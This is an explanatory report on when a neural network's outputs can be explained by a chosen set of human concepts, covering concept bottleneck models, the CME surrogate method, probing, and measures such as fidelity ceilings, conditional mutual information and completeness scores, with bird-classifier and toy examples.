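# When a neural network can and cannot be explained by a chosen set of human concepts

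## What does it mean to explain a network by a set of concepts?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's outputs in terms of properties that people can name and judge. The standard example is a network that takes a photograph of a bird and outputs its species. A person would usually infer the species from a few traits, such as wing colour and beak shape. The network starts from more than 250,000 pixel values, and training pushes it towards the right species using whatever features work. It may use wing colour and beak shape, the background, or a texture that no field guide mentions. Determining whether the traits account for the network's outputs first requires a precise definition of what that would mean.

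A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, called activations. Unlike activations, concepts have names, such as "has a red wing". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for matters of degree. Other researchers use the word more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) identifies four kinds of concept in the literature, including clusters of similar samples that a network forms without human help. This report focuses on what that paper calls symbolic concepts, which are attributes that people define in advance. These need concept labels, so a person or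 another model has to record, for example, whether each bird has a red wing.

### The birds and their labels

Several of the studies discussed below take their labels from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from the image site Flickr. Its creators took a vocabulary of traits from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged it into 28 groups containing 312 yes-or-no attributes, 15 of them for belly colour. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then labelled every photograph.

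The labels are noisy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that each label came from a single worker with no expertise in birds, and that where one worker marked a belly as red, another marked it as rufous, a reddish brown. To clean the labels, they first took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows had black wings in the data, they labelled every crow as having black wings. Then they dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote. That left 112 of the original 312 attributes, and later work usually starts from these 112.

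After the vote, the labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. A crow whose wings are out of sight is still labelled "black wings", and a female gets the same labels as a male with quite different plumage. The true labels therefore work rather like a code for the species, and a model can get some of them from the photograph only by recognising the species first. Caltech warns on the dataset's web page that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which many vision networks get their initial training. Koh and colleagues' bird networks began from ImageNet training, so their accuracy scores may be a little too high.

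### The definition

The term comes from Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*. They call a network *f* concept-decomposable if a composition of two functions approximates it well:

f(x) ≈ q(p(x))

Here x is the input, p maps it to a list of concept values, and q maps that list to an output. In their example, p takes a photograph of a bird and returns the colours of its wings and head, and q takes those colours and returns "red-headed woodpecker".

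The definition is demanding mainly because q receives only the concept values. It must therefore give the same output for any two photographs whose values agree, however different the photographs look. Suppose p returns the true concept values, and the network outputs "crow" for one photograph and "raven" for another with identical values. Then no q can match the network on both. Every such pair counts against the claim that these concepts explain this network.

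To test a network, a researcher builds a concept surrogate, a pair of functions p and q fitted to imitate the network. The usual score is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Unlike accuracy, fidelity falls when the surrogate corrects the network's mistakes, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity reproduces all of them.

A network is concept-decomposable only with respect to a particular set of concepts. If a network's outputs depend only on wing colour, a list that includes wing colour will explain it, and a list of beak shapes probably won't. The list can also include too much. If it contains the 200 species names, a surrogate that simply outputs the true species will agree with the network whenever the network is right. Any accurate network will then look well explained, even though we have learned nothing about how it works.

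Leaving a single concept out of the set can make an explanation useless. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a model whose input is a row of independent coin flips and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. A surrogate given every flip as a concept can match the model exactly, but without any one of the flips it does no better than guessing. Networks that classify photographs are presumably less sensitive to a missing concept, but the example shows that a nearly complete set of concepts does not guarantee a nearly complete explanation.

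The property is also a matter of degree, since "approximates it well" comes with no threshold. Kůr and colleagues replace the phrase with a number. Writing C(x) for whatever the concepts contribute on input x, they define a network's model completeness error as

inf<sub>η</sub> RMSE(f, η ∘ C)

The error is the smallest typical gap, measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), between the network's outputs and those of any eligible function η that computes an output from the concepts alone. An error of zero means that the outputs can be recovered from the concepts, at least to within any gap, however small. Comparing this with the 2020 definition requires care because its C(x) comes from the network's activations and may hold a whole vector for each concept, which can contain much more than whether the wing is red.

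### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether some concepts "explain" a bird classifier may have any of these questions in mind:

- **Do the concepts suffice for the task?** Could someone who knew only the true concept values work out the species? The answer depends on the birds and the labels, and no network comes into it.
- **Do the activations contain the concepts?** Could someone with access to the network's inner layers recover the concept values from them?
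- **Do the network's outputs depend on nothing else?** Once the concept values are fixed, does anything further about the photograph change the answer? This is the question that concept-decomposability tries to capture.

A toy case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose there are two species, A with red wings and B with brown wings, and four equally common kinds of photograph. The network's activations record both wing colour and background, but its last layer uses only the background.

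| Wing | Background | True species | Network's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red | water | A | A |
| red | land | A | B |
| brown | water | B | A |
| brown | land | B | B |

Take wing colour as the only concept. It suffices for the task, since it settles the species every time, and the activations contain it. Yet the best possible surrogate built on wing colour matches the network on only half of the photographs, which is no better than a coin. Now take the background as the only concept. It is useless for telling A from B, but the activations contain it too, and a surrogate built on it matches the network every time. So the concept that solves the task explains nothing about this network, and the one that explains the network completely is no help with the task. (If red wings had only ever appeared over water and brown wings only over land, both surrogates would have had perfect fidelity,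 and the score could not have told them apart.)

Researchers find out what activations contain by using a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept's value from them. A linear probe predicts the value using a weighted sum of the activations. One known weakness is that a probe trained on a language model can score well by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give the words random labels and see whether the probe does just as well on those.

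A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, list three possible reasons for the failure: the activations lack the information, the probe is not powerful enough to extract it, or there are too few examples to reveal it. They also give a case where the activations hold only part of the information. If the activations hold only the square of a number, its size can be recovered, but no probe can determine its sign.

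A probe can find a concept in a network's activations even if the output doesn't depend on that concept. Su and Zhang prove this with an example much like the table above. The activations hold two independent numbers, M and Z, and the output is the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. In their terms, the network encodes M without using it. A network that uses a concept may also depend on other things. For example, it could use wing colour and the background together.

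The same gap can appear in networks that nobody designed to have it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a grid of patches, to count black shapes on simple synthetic images, which it did with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the activations of a single patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different number of shapes, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same kind of patch, yet swapping its activations could flip the answer from 1 to 2. They tentatively suggest that by the final layers the network has already moved the count to a separate summary position, from which it computes the output.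 The experiment used one small network and 20 pairs of images, so it is weak evidence of how common the mismatch is.

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work showing that an object's category can be read from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. They recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the behaviour changes.

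### Networks with the form built in

A concept bottleneck model is a network built so that it must have the form q(p(x)), rather than one examined for that form after training. Earlier researchers had built such systems to recognise faces and animals, and Koh and colleagues gave a simple way to convert almost any modern network into one. Their method resizes one layer to have exactly one unit per concept, and adds a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for departing from its concept label. The network up to and including that layer is p, and the rest is q.

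They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent training** fits p to predict concept labels from photographs, and separately fits q to predict species from the true labels. Once the model is in use, q receives p's predictions instead, errors included. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) names this mismatch as a weakness of the method.
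- **Sequential training** fits p first, in the same way, and then fits q to p's predictions, so q can adapt to p's typical mistakes.
- **Joint training** fits both at once by minimising the species error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero this becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training.

On the birds, the independent and sequential versions got about 24% of test photographs wrong and the joint version 20%, against 17.5% for a standard network. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, the bottleneck models did as well as the standard network or slightly better. The bottleneck's effect on accuracy therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task and the concepts.

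In return, users can intervene on the model's concept values. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set the bone spur value to zero and see whether the predicted grade changes. Probing a standard network does not allow this. Linear probes on the standard bird network also got more concept values wrong, 9% on average compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues regard accurate probes as necessary but not sufficient for explaining a trained network through concepts.

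*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on bottleneck models, explains that their design assumes the input holds no further information about the right answer once the concept values are known. In other words, the concepts are assumed to be sufficient for the task. If the assumption fails, either the model loses accuracy or the missing information leaks through the concept layer in disguised form. Kazhdan and colleagues also require the concepts to be learnable from the data. They treat bottleneck models as a special case of concept decomposition, enforced by design, and note that an ordinary network may have this form without anyone having imposed it.

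Even a bottleneck model can fit this form only loosely. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird classifiers, q receives a real-valued score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and a score can carry more information than the answer to "is the wing red?". Kůr and colleagues therefore classify these versions as concept embedding models and reserve the name "concept bottleneck model" for those that pass on only values between 0 and 1.

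Koh and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the toy example, using photographs of birds. They cut out the birds and pasted them onto new scenes, giving each species its own type of place during training, and then shuffled the places for the test. The birds' traits were still as good a guide to the species as before. The standard network got 63% of the shuffled photographs wrong, which Koh and colleagues attribute to its reliance on the scenery, which none of the 112 traits describe. The bottleneck models did better, with errors of 48% to 50%, but that is still about twice their error on ordinary photographs. Their concept errors also roughly doubled, to about 7%. Pasted birds may be harder to recognise, which could explain some of these increases. But the q(p(x)) form alone doesn't prevent p from predicting "red wing" partly from the trees.

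## How was a trained network first tested for this?

An ordinary network has no concept layer, so a researcher has to fit p and q after training. Kazhdan and colleagues presented a procedure for this, Concept-based Model Extraction (CME), at a workshop in 2020.

CME combined two older lines of work. Researchers had long approximated neural networks with simpler models, such as decision trees or lists of rules. But these models took the same input as the network, and a rule about individual pixels is hard for a person to use. Other researchers had looked for concepts in activations, but they typically ranked the concepts by importance without showing how those concepts combine to produce an output.

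CME is based on the idea that a network that relies on a concept must encode it somewhere in its activations. If so, probes can supply p, and a simple classifier fitted to the network's outputs can supply q.

### The procedure

CME needs the trained network, its training data, and concept labels for a small part of that data. It then takes five steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the activations at each layer.
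2. For every combination of a layer and a concept, train a probe to predict the concept's value from that layer's activations.
3. For each concept, keep only the probe with the lowest error rate. The probes that remain make up p.
4. Apply p to all the training images, including those without concept labels, and pair each list of predicted values with the network's own output for that image.
5. Train a decision tree or a logistic regression (a classifier based on weighted sums) to predict the output from the predicted values. This is q.

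Written out, with h<sub>i</sub>(x) for the activations of the layer chosen for concept i and g<sub>i</sub> for the probe on that layer, the first function is

p(x) = (g<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>1</sub>(x)), …, g<sub>k</sub>(h<sub>k</sub>(x)))

Choosing a layer separately for each concept matters because early layers tend to hold simple features and later layers more abstract ones, so no single layer suits every concept equally well. This requires many probes, 1,120 for 112 concepts and ten layers. But each probe is small, and Kazhdan and colleagues point out that training them takes far fewer resources than training a concept bottleneck model on the full dataset.

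CME can also treat "shape" as a single concept with the values square, ellipse and heart. Most methods at the time would have split it into three yes-or-no concepts, which would let a surrogate predict that one object is both a square and a heart. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty concept methods, credits CME with suggesting this extension.

*Enhancing Interpretability* (2023), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and includes related work on networks that process graphs. Much the same method is still used for images, but mostly to build working classifiers. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes models whose developers freeze a trained network, fit a small model that turns its activations into concept scores, and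 train a final classifier on those scores. The developers usually judge the result by its accuracy on the task, not its fidelity to the original network. They usually take labelled images from another dataset or generate labels with a model trained on both images and text, and rarely have people label the concepts in their own images.

Accuracy is a poor check on the concepts in such models. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a model can reach competitive accuracy using random mixtures of the activations, which stand for no concept. With enough of these mixtures, the final classifier can reconstruct the original activations and work from those. CME probably has less of this problem because its q receives predicted labels rather than real-valued scores.

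### Shapes whose concepts are known

Kazhdan and colleagues first tried CME on a problem where they knew what it should find. They used dSprites, a collection of small computer-generated images, each showing one white shape. The images differ in shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The full collection covers every combination with 737,280 images, and the experiments used a subset of 36,864.

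The test used two networks of the same design, with three convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the image) followed by two dense layers (in which every unit receives all the previous layer's values). One network was trained to identify the shape in each image, and the other to distinguish all 18 combinations of three shapes and six scales. Both classified every test image correctly.

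Because the concepts define the classes here, shape, or shape and scale, must determine the outputs of a network that is always right. A nearly perfect surrogate therefore has to exist. The experiment tests whether CME can find it, so a low fidelity score would have been evidence of a problem with CME rather than with the networks.

CME did find it, using concept labels for only 100 images. To train the probes with so few labels, Kazhdan and colleagues used label spreading, which extends known labels to unlabelled images with similar activations. The surrogate's fidelity was 100% on the shape task and 99.3% on the shape-and-scale task. The decision tree for the first network correctly separated the classes by shape.

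The probes did well on the concepts each task needed and badly on the others. Kazhdan and colleagues take this as a sign that CME extracts the concept information the networks contain. That may be right, but some of the probes that did badly may have had too few examples. Horizontal and vertical position each had 16 possible values in this version of the data, so 100 labels gave only about six examples of each value.

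The baseline was a method from *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018). It takes one convolutional layer, averages each filter's activations over the whole image, and trains a logistic classifier for each concept on these averages. Fong and Vedaldi designed it to study how networks spread a concept across many filters. In the last convolutional layer of the network they examined most closely, a weighted combination of all the filters matched or beat the best single filter at recognising 88% of concepts. This is a good reason to train probes on whole layers, as CME does, rather than look for a single "red wing" unit.

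With Net2Vec supplying p, fidelity was 24.5% on the shape task and 38.3% on the shape-and-scale task, even though Kazhdan and colleagues picked the convolutional layer that suited it best. Some of the gap is probably because CME found the relevant concepts of the shape-and-scale network in its dense layers, which Net2Vec does not use. But 24.5% is strangely low, since the three shapes are equally common in the data and a surrogate that always predicted "square" would score about 33%. We therefore can't learn much from this baseline about how CME compares with a well-fitted alternative.

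### The birds

The second experiment used the Caltech birds and the 112 cleaned-up attributes. The network was an Inception-v3, a standard image classifier of the time, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the birds. It named the right species for 82.7% of the test photographs. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) gives 81.7% for its own standard network on this dataset. CME received concept labels for 15 photographs of each species, or 3,000 photographs. Nobody knew in advance which of the attributes, if any, this network used.

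Kazhdan and colleagues also used a sequential concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had already trained on the birds. This model performs the same task as the Inception network using the same 112 concepts, but it was not trained to imitate that network. Kazhdan and colleagues treated it as an upper bound on how much concept information a model could learn from these photographs and how accurately it could identify the species from that information.

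| Model | Right species | Same output as the birds network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds network | 82.7% | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| CME surrogate | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Net2Vec surrogate | 69.8% | 73.8% |

The CME surrogate gave a different answer from the network on about one photograph in four. Both can have been right on at most 70.8% of the photographs, so they must have given the same wrong species on at least 3.6%.

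CME's advantage over Net2Vec almost disappeared here. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest this is because the bird attributes are yes-or-no, so CME gains nothing from being able to handle concepts with more than two values, and because Inception-v3 has so many convolutional layers that the last one probably holds fairly abstract features.

The bottleneck model agreed with the network about three percentage points more often than the surrogate did, even though only the surrogate was trained on the network's outputs. The surrogate's score had a spread of about three points over five runs, so I think this is weak evidence of a real difference.

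### Counting mistakes per photograph

One possible reason for the low fidelity is that p gets the concepts wrong. The usual way to check is to score each concept separately and average the scores. Kazhdan and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of traits marked present that really are present with the share of traits really present that p found. The bottleneck model scored 92%, CME 86.3% and Net2Vec 85.9%. Koh and colleagues had reached only 77% when they probed a similar network at its fully connected layer, so the result seems to depend a good deal on which layer researchers probe.

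An average of this kind doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed across images. Kazhdan and colleagues illustrate this with the shape-and-scale task. Suppose p predicts shape correctly for 90% of images and scale correctly for 90%. The mistakes affect 10% of images if both predictions fail on the same ones, but 20% if they fail on different ones. The average concept accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second, accuracy on the task can't exceed 80% because the task requires both concepts.

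They therefore proposed a measure called misprediction overlap:

MPO(m) = the share of test images with at least m concepts predicted wrongly

Plotting this measure for every m from 0 upwards shows whether the mistakes are spread across many images or concentrated in a few. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) later used the same measure to compare concept-based models.

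For CME on the birds, MPO(4) was 0.25, so a quarter of the test photographs had at least four concepts wrong. Four errors out of 112 can matter, because two similar species can differ in only a handful of traits. But the 80% cap in the example depends on every combination of values being a separate class. With 112 overlapping traits, q can sometimes predict the right species even when one or two traits are wrong.

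The mistakes also seem to be concentrated in some of the photographs. Koh and colleagues' sequential model got 3.4% of concept values wrong on average, or nearly four per photograph. If mistakes at that rate were independent, about half of all photographs would have four or more. CME's concept predictions were worse than that model's, yet only a quarter of its photographs had four or more mistakes. This is probably because the labels describe the species, so mistaking one species for another gets several traits wrong at once.

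### Supplying the true concepts

Kazhdan and colleagues then asked how well the concepts would do if p made no mistakes. They trained a logistic regression to predict the species from the true concept labels, with no photograph involved, and it was right 96.4% of the time. They ranked the concepts by the size of their weights in this model and found that the top 32 were enough for over 96%. (In principle, eight yes-or-no traits could distinguish 256 species, so 32 is not a surprisingly small number.)

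Next they returned to the predicted concepts and corrected them, starting with the most important. They replaced that concept's predicted values with the true ones in both the training and test data, trained a new q, and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with the top two concepts, the top three, and so on up to 32. Accuracy rose to over 96% for both the concept bottleneck model and CME.

Koh and colleagues had run similar interventions on their bottleneck models, but under stricter conditions. They did not retrain q, and they used a trait's true value only if the trait was visible in the photograph. Kazhdan and colleagues retrained q after each correction and do not mention limiting corrections to visible traits.

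They did not change the birds network itself, although they present the result as a way to improve it by about 14 percentage points using only 30% of the concepts. The higher score comes from a classifier that receives the true concept values for the test photographs, which someone using the network would not normally have. The score indicates how much a network could gain if it learned those 32 concepts perfectly.

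### The argument about the birds network

From these results, Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the birds network is not concept-decomposable with respect to the 112 attributes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The concept bottleneck model relies only on concept information that can be learned from the data, and it sets an upper bound on the accuracy such information allows. It reaches 75.7%.
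2. The birds network reaches 82.7%.
3. Therefore the birds network must rely on information other than the concepts.
4. Therefore the low fidelity of the CME and Net2Vec surrogates is a consequence of how the network works, and the chosen concepts cannot explain its behaviour.

Much depends on the first premise, which treats the performance of one trained model as a limit on all of them.

Supplying the true concept values also improved the bottleneck model, even though it had been trained directly to predict those concepts. Kazhdan and colleagues infer that the necessary concept information is "not learnable from the data". On this view, the problem probably lies in the photographs, which may not represent some key concepts well, and a different architecture or training method would not fix it.

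Both conclusions depend on the two conditions mentioned earlier, that the concepts suffice for the task and that a network can learn them from the data. According to Kazhdan and colleagues, no concept-based approach can achieve high accuracy unless both hold. The dSprites tasks meet both. They consider the bird attributes sufficient, given the 96.4% accuracy from true labels, but not learnable. They note that earlier concept-based work did not discuss what to do when either condition fails, and they leave open how to find a sufficient set of concepts and ensure that a network can learn it. In their workshop slides, they add that concepts in imaging tasks often lack a rigorous definition, and they suggest trying the method in fields such as physics or drug discovery, where concepts are better defined.

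## How is the share explained by the concepts measured?

The CME surrogate matched the birds network on 74.4% of photographs. We can't tell from this figure alone whether CME did a poor job or whether no surrogate could do much better with the same concepts. To find out, we need to know the highest fidelity that any surrogate could reach with those concepts.

### The highest possible fidelity

Suppose q receives the true concept values rather than predicted ones. It can then match the network on every input only if the network gives the same output for all inputs with the same concept values. If the network does this, a lookup table of its output for each combination of values is a perfect q.

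If the network gives several outputs within one combination, q can match only one of them, and its best choice is the most common. Averaging over all combinations gives the highest possible fidelity:

Σ<sub>v</sub> P(c(x) = v) · max<sub>y</sub> P(f(x) = y | c(x) = v)

c(x) is the list of true concept values for input x, v ranges over the possible combinations of these values, and y over the network's possible outputs. The table shows the calculation for 100 images with two concepts.

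| Concept values | Images | Network's outputs | Most that q can match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pointed ears, long tail | 50 | 50 cat | 50 |
| pointed ears, short tail | 30 | 20 dog, 10 cat | 20 |
| floppy ears, long tail | 20 | 10 dog, 10 fox | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **60 cat, 30 dog, 10 fox** | **80** |

A surrogate built on these concept values can match the network on at most 80% of the images, even if q is more flexible or sometimes picks its output at random. Without any concepts, a surrogate could match the network on 60 images by always answering "cat", so the two concepts add at most 20 percentage points.

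Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, proved the formula for the simplest case, a single yes-or-no concept and a network with two outputs. They code both as +1 and −1, which gives

½ + ½ Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> |E[f(x) | c(x) = ℓ]| · P(c(x) = ℓ)

where ℓ is +1 or −1 and E stands for an average. Suppose the network answers "zebra" (+1) for 90% of striped images. Its average output on them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and half of 1 + 0.8 is 0.9, the share of the more common answer. The proof follows the same steps as the table: sort the inputs into four groups by concept value and output, then keep the larger group for each concept value. As Feng and colleagues point out, anyone with concept labels and the network's outputs can estimate this by counting, without training another model.

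They regard the result as a measure of whether a concept is sufficient for an output, rather than necessary. Nearly every image that a good classifier labels "Persian cat" shows a member of the cat family, so the concept "cat family" is nearly necessary for that output, but it is far from sufficient because most members of the cat family aren't Persians.

Counting works only if the data contain many inputs for each combination of concept values. A list of 112 yes-or-no attributes allows more than 10<sup>33</sup> combinations. If every photograph in a sample has a different combination, the formula returns 100% for any network. With a long list of concepts, researchers therefore have to fit a surrogate on some inputs and measure its fidelity on others. Apart from sampling error, the measured fidelity is a lower bound on the ceiling.

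The figures in the previous section give such a bound for the birds. The logistic regression that used true concept labels named the right species in 96.4% of photographs, and the network in 82.7%. Both must have been right, so they agreed, on at least 79% of photographs. The ceiling for the true bird labels is therefore at least 79%, above the 74.4% that CME reached with predicted labels.

Predicted labels have their own ceiling, given by the same formula with p(x) in place of c(x). It is often lower than the ceiling for the true values, because mistakes mix up inputs that the true values would separate, but it can also be higher. In the table's last row, suppose a probe wrongly predicts "short tail" for exactly the ten images that the network classifies as "dog". These mistakes separate the dogs from the foxes, so q can match the network on all 20 images. This could plausibly happen because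 the probe reads the same activations that the network uses to compute its output.

### How much the input still tells us

Fidelity only counts matches. Another approach is to ask whether the input tells us anything more about the output once we know the concept values. The standard measure of this is conditional mutual information:

I(X; f(X) | C) = H(f(X) | C) − H(f(X) | X, C)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. X is the input and C its concept values. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026), which uses the same measure to study fairness in datasets, notes that it is never negative and equals zero only when the two quantities are independent given the third.

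For an ordinary classifier, the last term is zero because the input determines the output. This leaves the average uncertainty about the output among inputs with the same concept values. In the table, this uncertainty is 0 bits for the first row, 0.92 for the second and 1 for the third, or 0.48 bits on average. The uncertainty is 1.30 bits before we know the concepts, so knowing them removes about 63% of it.

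This measure reaches zero exactly when the fidelity ceiling reaches 100%, but below that it can fall while the ceiling stays the same. Suppose a network calls 90 of 100 images "cat" and 10 "dog". A concept splits them into 50 images that are all called "cat" and 50 that include all 10 called "dog". The best guess is "cat" in both halves, so the ceiling is 90% with or without the concept, but the concept lowers the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 0.36. Fidelity doesn't capture information that makes an output more or less likely without changing the best guess.

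*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the assumption that the concepts suffice for the task as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the right answer, not the network's output. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept sets usually fail this condition because labels are expensive and nobody can list every important concept in advance. As further evidence, the paper notes that models with automatically generated concept lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This is weaker evidence that the lists are incomplete, because the gap could also come from mistakes in predicting the concepts.

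### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that later work on the subject often uses or adapts. It applies to concepts that correspond to directions in a network's activations. The first step is to split the network at a chosen layer, so that f(x) = t(a(x)), where a(x) is the activations at that layer and t is all the layers after it. The calculation then goes as follows:

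1. Compute a concept score for each direction, which measures how strongly the activations point that way. Scores below a threshold become zero. For images, this happens separately at each location.
2. Pass the concept scores v(x) to a small trained network r, which turns them back into a full set of activations.
3. Feed those activations into the original later layers t and record the predicted class.
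4. Compare the accuracy of these predictions with the accuracy of the original network.

The completeness score is

(A<sub>concepts</sub> − A<sub>chance</sub>) / (A<sub>network</sub> − A<sub>chance</sub>)

A<sub>network</sub> is the original network's accuracy, A<sub>chance</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing, and

A<sub>concepts</sub> = sup<sub>r</sub> P(t(r(v(x))) gives the true label)

is the best accuracy that any r allows. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that they allow the same accuracy as the network.

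Yeh and colleagues use the network's own later layers, although training a new classifier on the concept scores would have been simpler. They do so because the measure then takes account of the architecture and parameters of the network it is supposed to explain, and because it needs less computation, since only r has to be trained. Their r had two layers and 500 hidden units.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. If r can be any function and t can output every class, r can map each set of concept scores to activations that make t output the best class for those scores. The later layers then impose no restriction. In their later book chapter, Yeh and colleagues describe A<sub>concepts</sub> as the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only the concept scores. In practice, the later layers affect the result only because r has a limited size and training may not find the best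 r.

A more serious problem is that the score is based on accuracy against the true labels, so it doesn't measure how much of the network's behaviour the concepts explain. Suppose a network that chooses between ten classes is right 80% of the time, and the version that works from concepts is right 66% of the time. Chance is 10%, so the completeness score is (66 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 0.8. The two agree on only 46% of inputs if the concept version is right on all the inputs that the network gets wrong. They agree on 86% if the concept version is right only where the network is right and repeats all of the network's mistakes. The score is 0.8 in both cases. It can even exceed 1 if the concepts allow better accuracy than the network achieves.

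The range is narrower when the accuracies are high. Yeh and colleagues applied their method to a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts gave a completeness score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, so the two versions must agree on between 79% and 99% of reviews. The method found these concepts by searching for directions that would make the score high, not by taking them from a human list. The researchers then looked at the text closest to each direction. One corresponded to phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", another to phrases with words such as "excellent" and "wonderful".

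Yeh and colleagues also divided the completeness score among the concepts. Each concept receives the average amount by which adding it to a subset of the others raises completeness, known in game theory as its Shapley value. The four film-review concepts received between 0.14 and 0.31 each. A concept with milder criticism received slightly more than the one with "worst" and "awful". They suggest that the milder concept helps with weakly negative reviews that the harsher one misses.

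Feng and colleagues avoid the problem with true labels by using the network's own outputs instead, since they want to know how a concept affects the model. They point out that if the question is how a loan model uses an applicant's profession, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. With its own outputs as the labels, the network is 100% accurate by definition, and the completeness score becomes the highest possible fidelity, rescaled so that chance is 0. For the 100 images in the table, with chance at one third, the score is 0.7.

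### Bounding the error through reconstruction

The highest possible fidelity depends on the best function q, but nobody can search through all functions to find it. Kůr and colleagues instead prove a calculable upper limit on the error.

They consider methods that come with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations a(x) into a concept representation C(x), and the decoder D turns that back into approximate activations. Feeding the approximate activations into the later layers t gives an imitation of the network, t(D(C(x))). Three errors are then of interest, each measured as a root mean squared gap:

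- **Reconstruction error** is the gap between the original and the rebuilt activations.
- **Fidelity error** is the gap between the outputs of the network and those of the imitation. These are numerical outputs, such as class scores, so this isn't one minus the share of matching answers.
- **Completeness error**, introduced earlier, is the smallest output gap that any function of C(x) can achieve.

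The result is

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The completeness error can't exceed the fidelity error because the decoder followed by the later layers is one function of C(x), and the best such function is at least as good. The other inequality requires the later layers to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the activations changes the output by at most L times as much. If the rebuilt activations are typically off by 0.1 and L is 5, the outputs are typically off by no more than 0.5. When the reconstruction is exact, the completeness and fidelity errors are both zero, even without the Lipschitz condition.

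The remaining assumptions are mild. The outputs and activations must be lists of real numbers, the errors must be finite, and all three errors must refer to the same distribution of inputs. Many common layers satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the usual way to find L for several layers in a row, multiplying the limits for each layer, can give a value that is much too large. The result gives no guarantee for inputs from a different distribution.

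Kůr and colleagues measured how close the fidelity error comes to its upper limit in a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They used five methods to extract 5, 25 or 50 concepts at two points near the end of the network. The error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it one step earlier. It was this far below the limit partly because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affect the final layer's output. The researchers also trained other functions of C(x) to predict the network's outputs. These reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoder was close to the best function they could find, though a better one may exist.

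This result is useful for concepts that an algorithm discovers. Many discovery methods already train an encoder and decoder to minimise reconstruction error, which also lowers an upper limit on the completeness error. If the limit is still too high, researchers can usually extract more concepts.

The limit on completeness error is much less useful for a fixed list of human concepts. A set of probes for wing colour, beak shape and so on has no decoder, and Kůr and colleagues note that their guarantees don't apply directly to such probes. A researcher could train a decoder, but it would probably reconstruct the activations poorly, because they contain much that isn't on the list. The limit would then be high, but the completeness error could still be low. In the toy example with wings and backgrounds, the activations recorded both properties but the output depended only on the background. Using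 the background as the only concept therefore gives a completeness error of zero, but the reconstruction error is substantial because the background can't be used to recover wing colour.

A low limit can also be uninformative. If we call every individual activation a "concept", the reconstruction and completeness are both perfect, but no one has learned anything. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

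### Choosing a surrogate people can follow

None of these measures limits how complicated q can be. A lookup table with a million rows may have perfect fidelity, but nobody could use it to understand a network. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between a surrogate's fidelity, its complexity and its coverage, which is the range of inputs on which it is supposed to imitate the network. For a given complexity, narrowing this range usually raises the fidelity.

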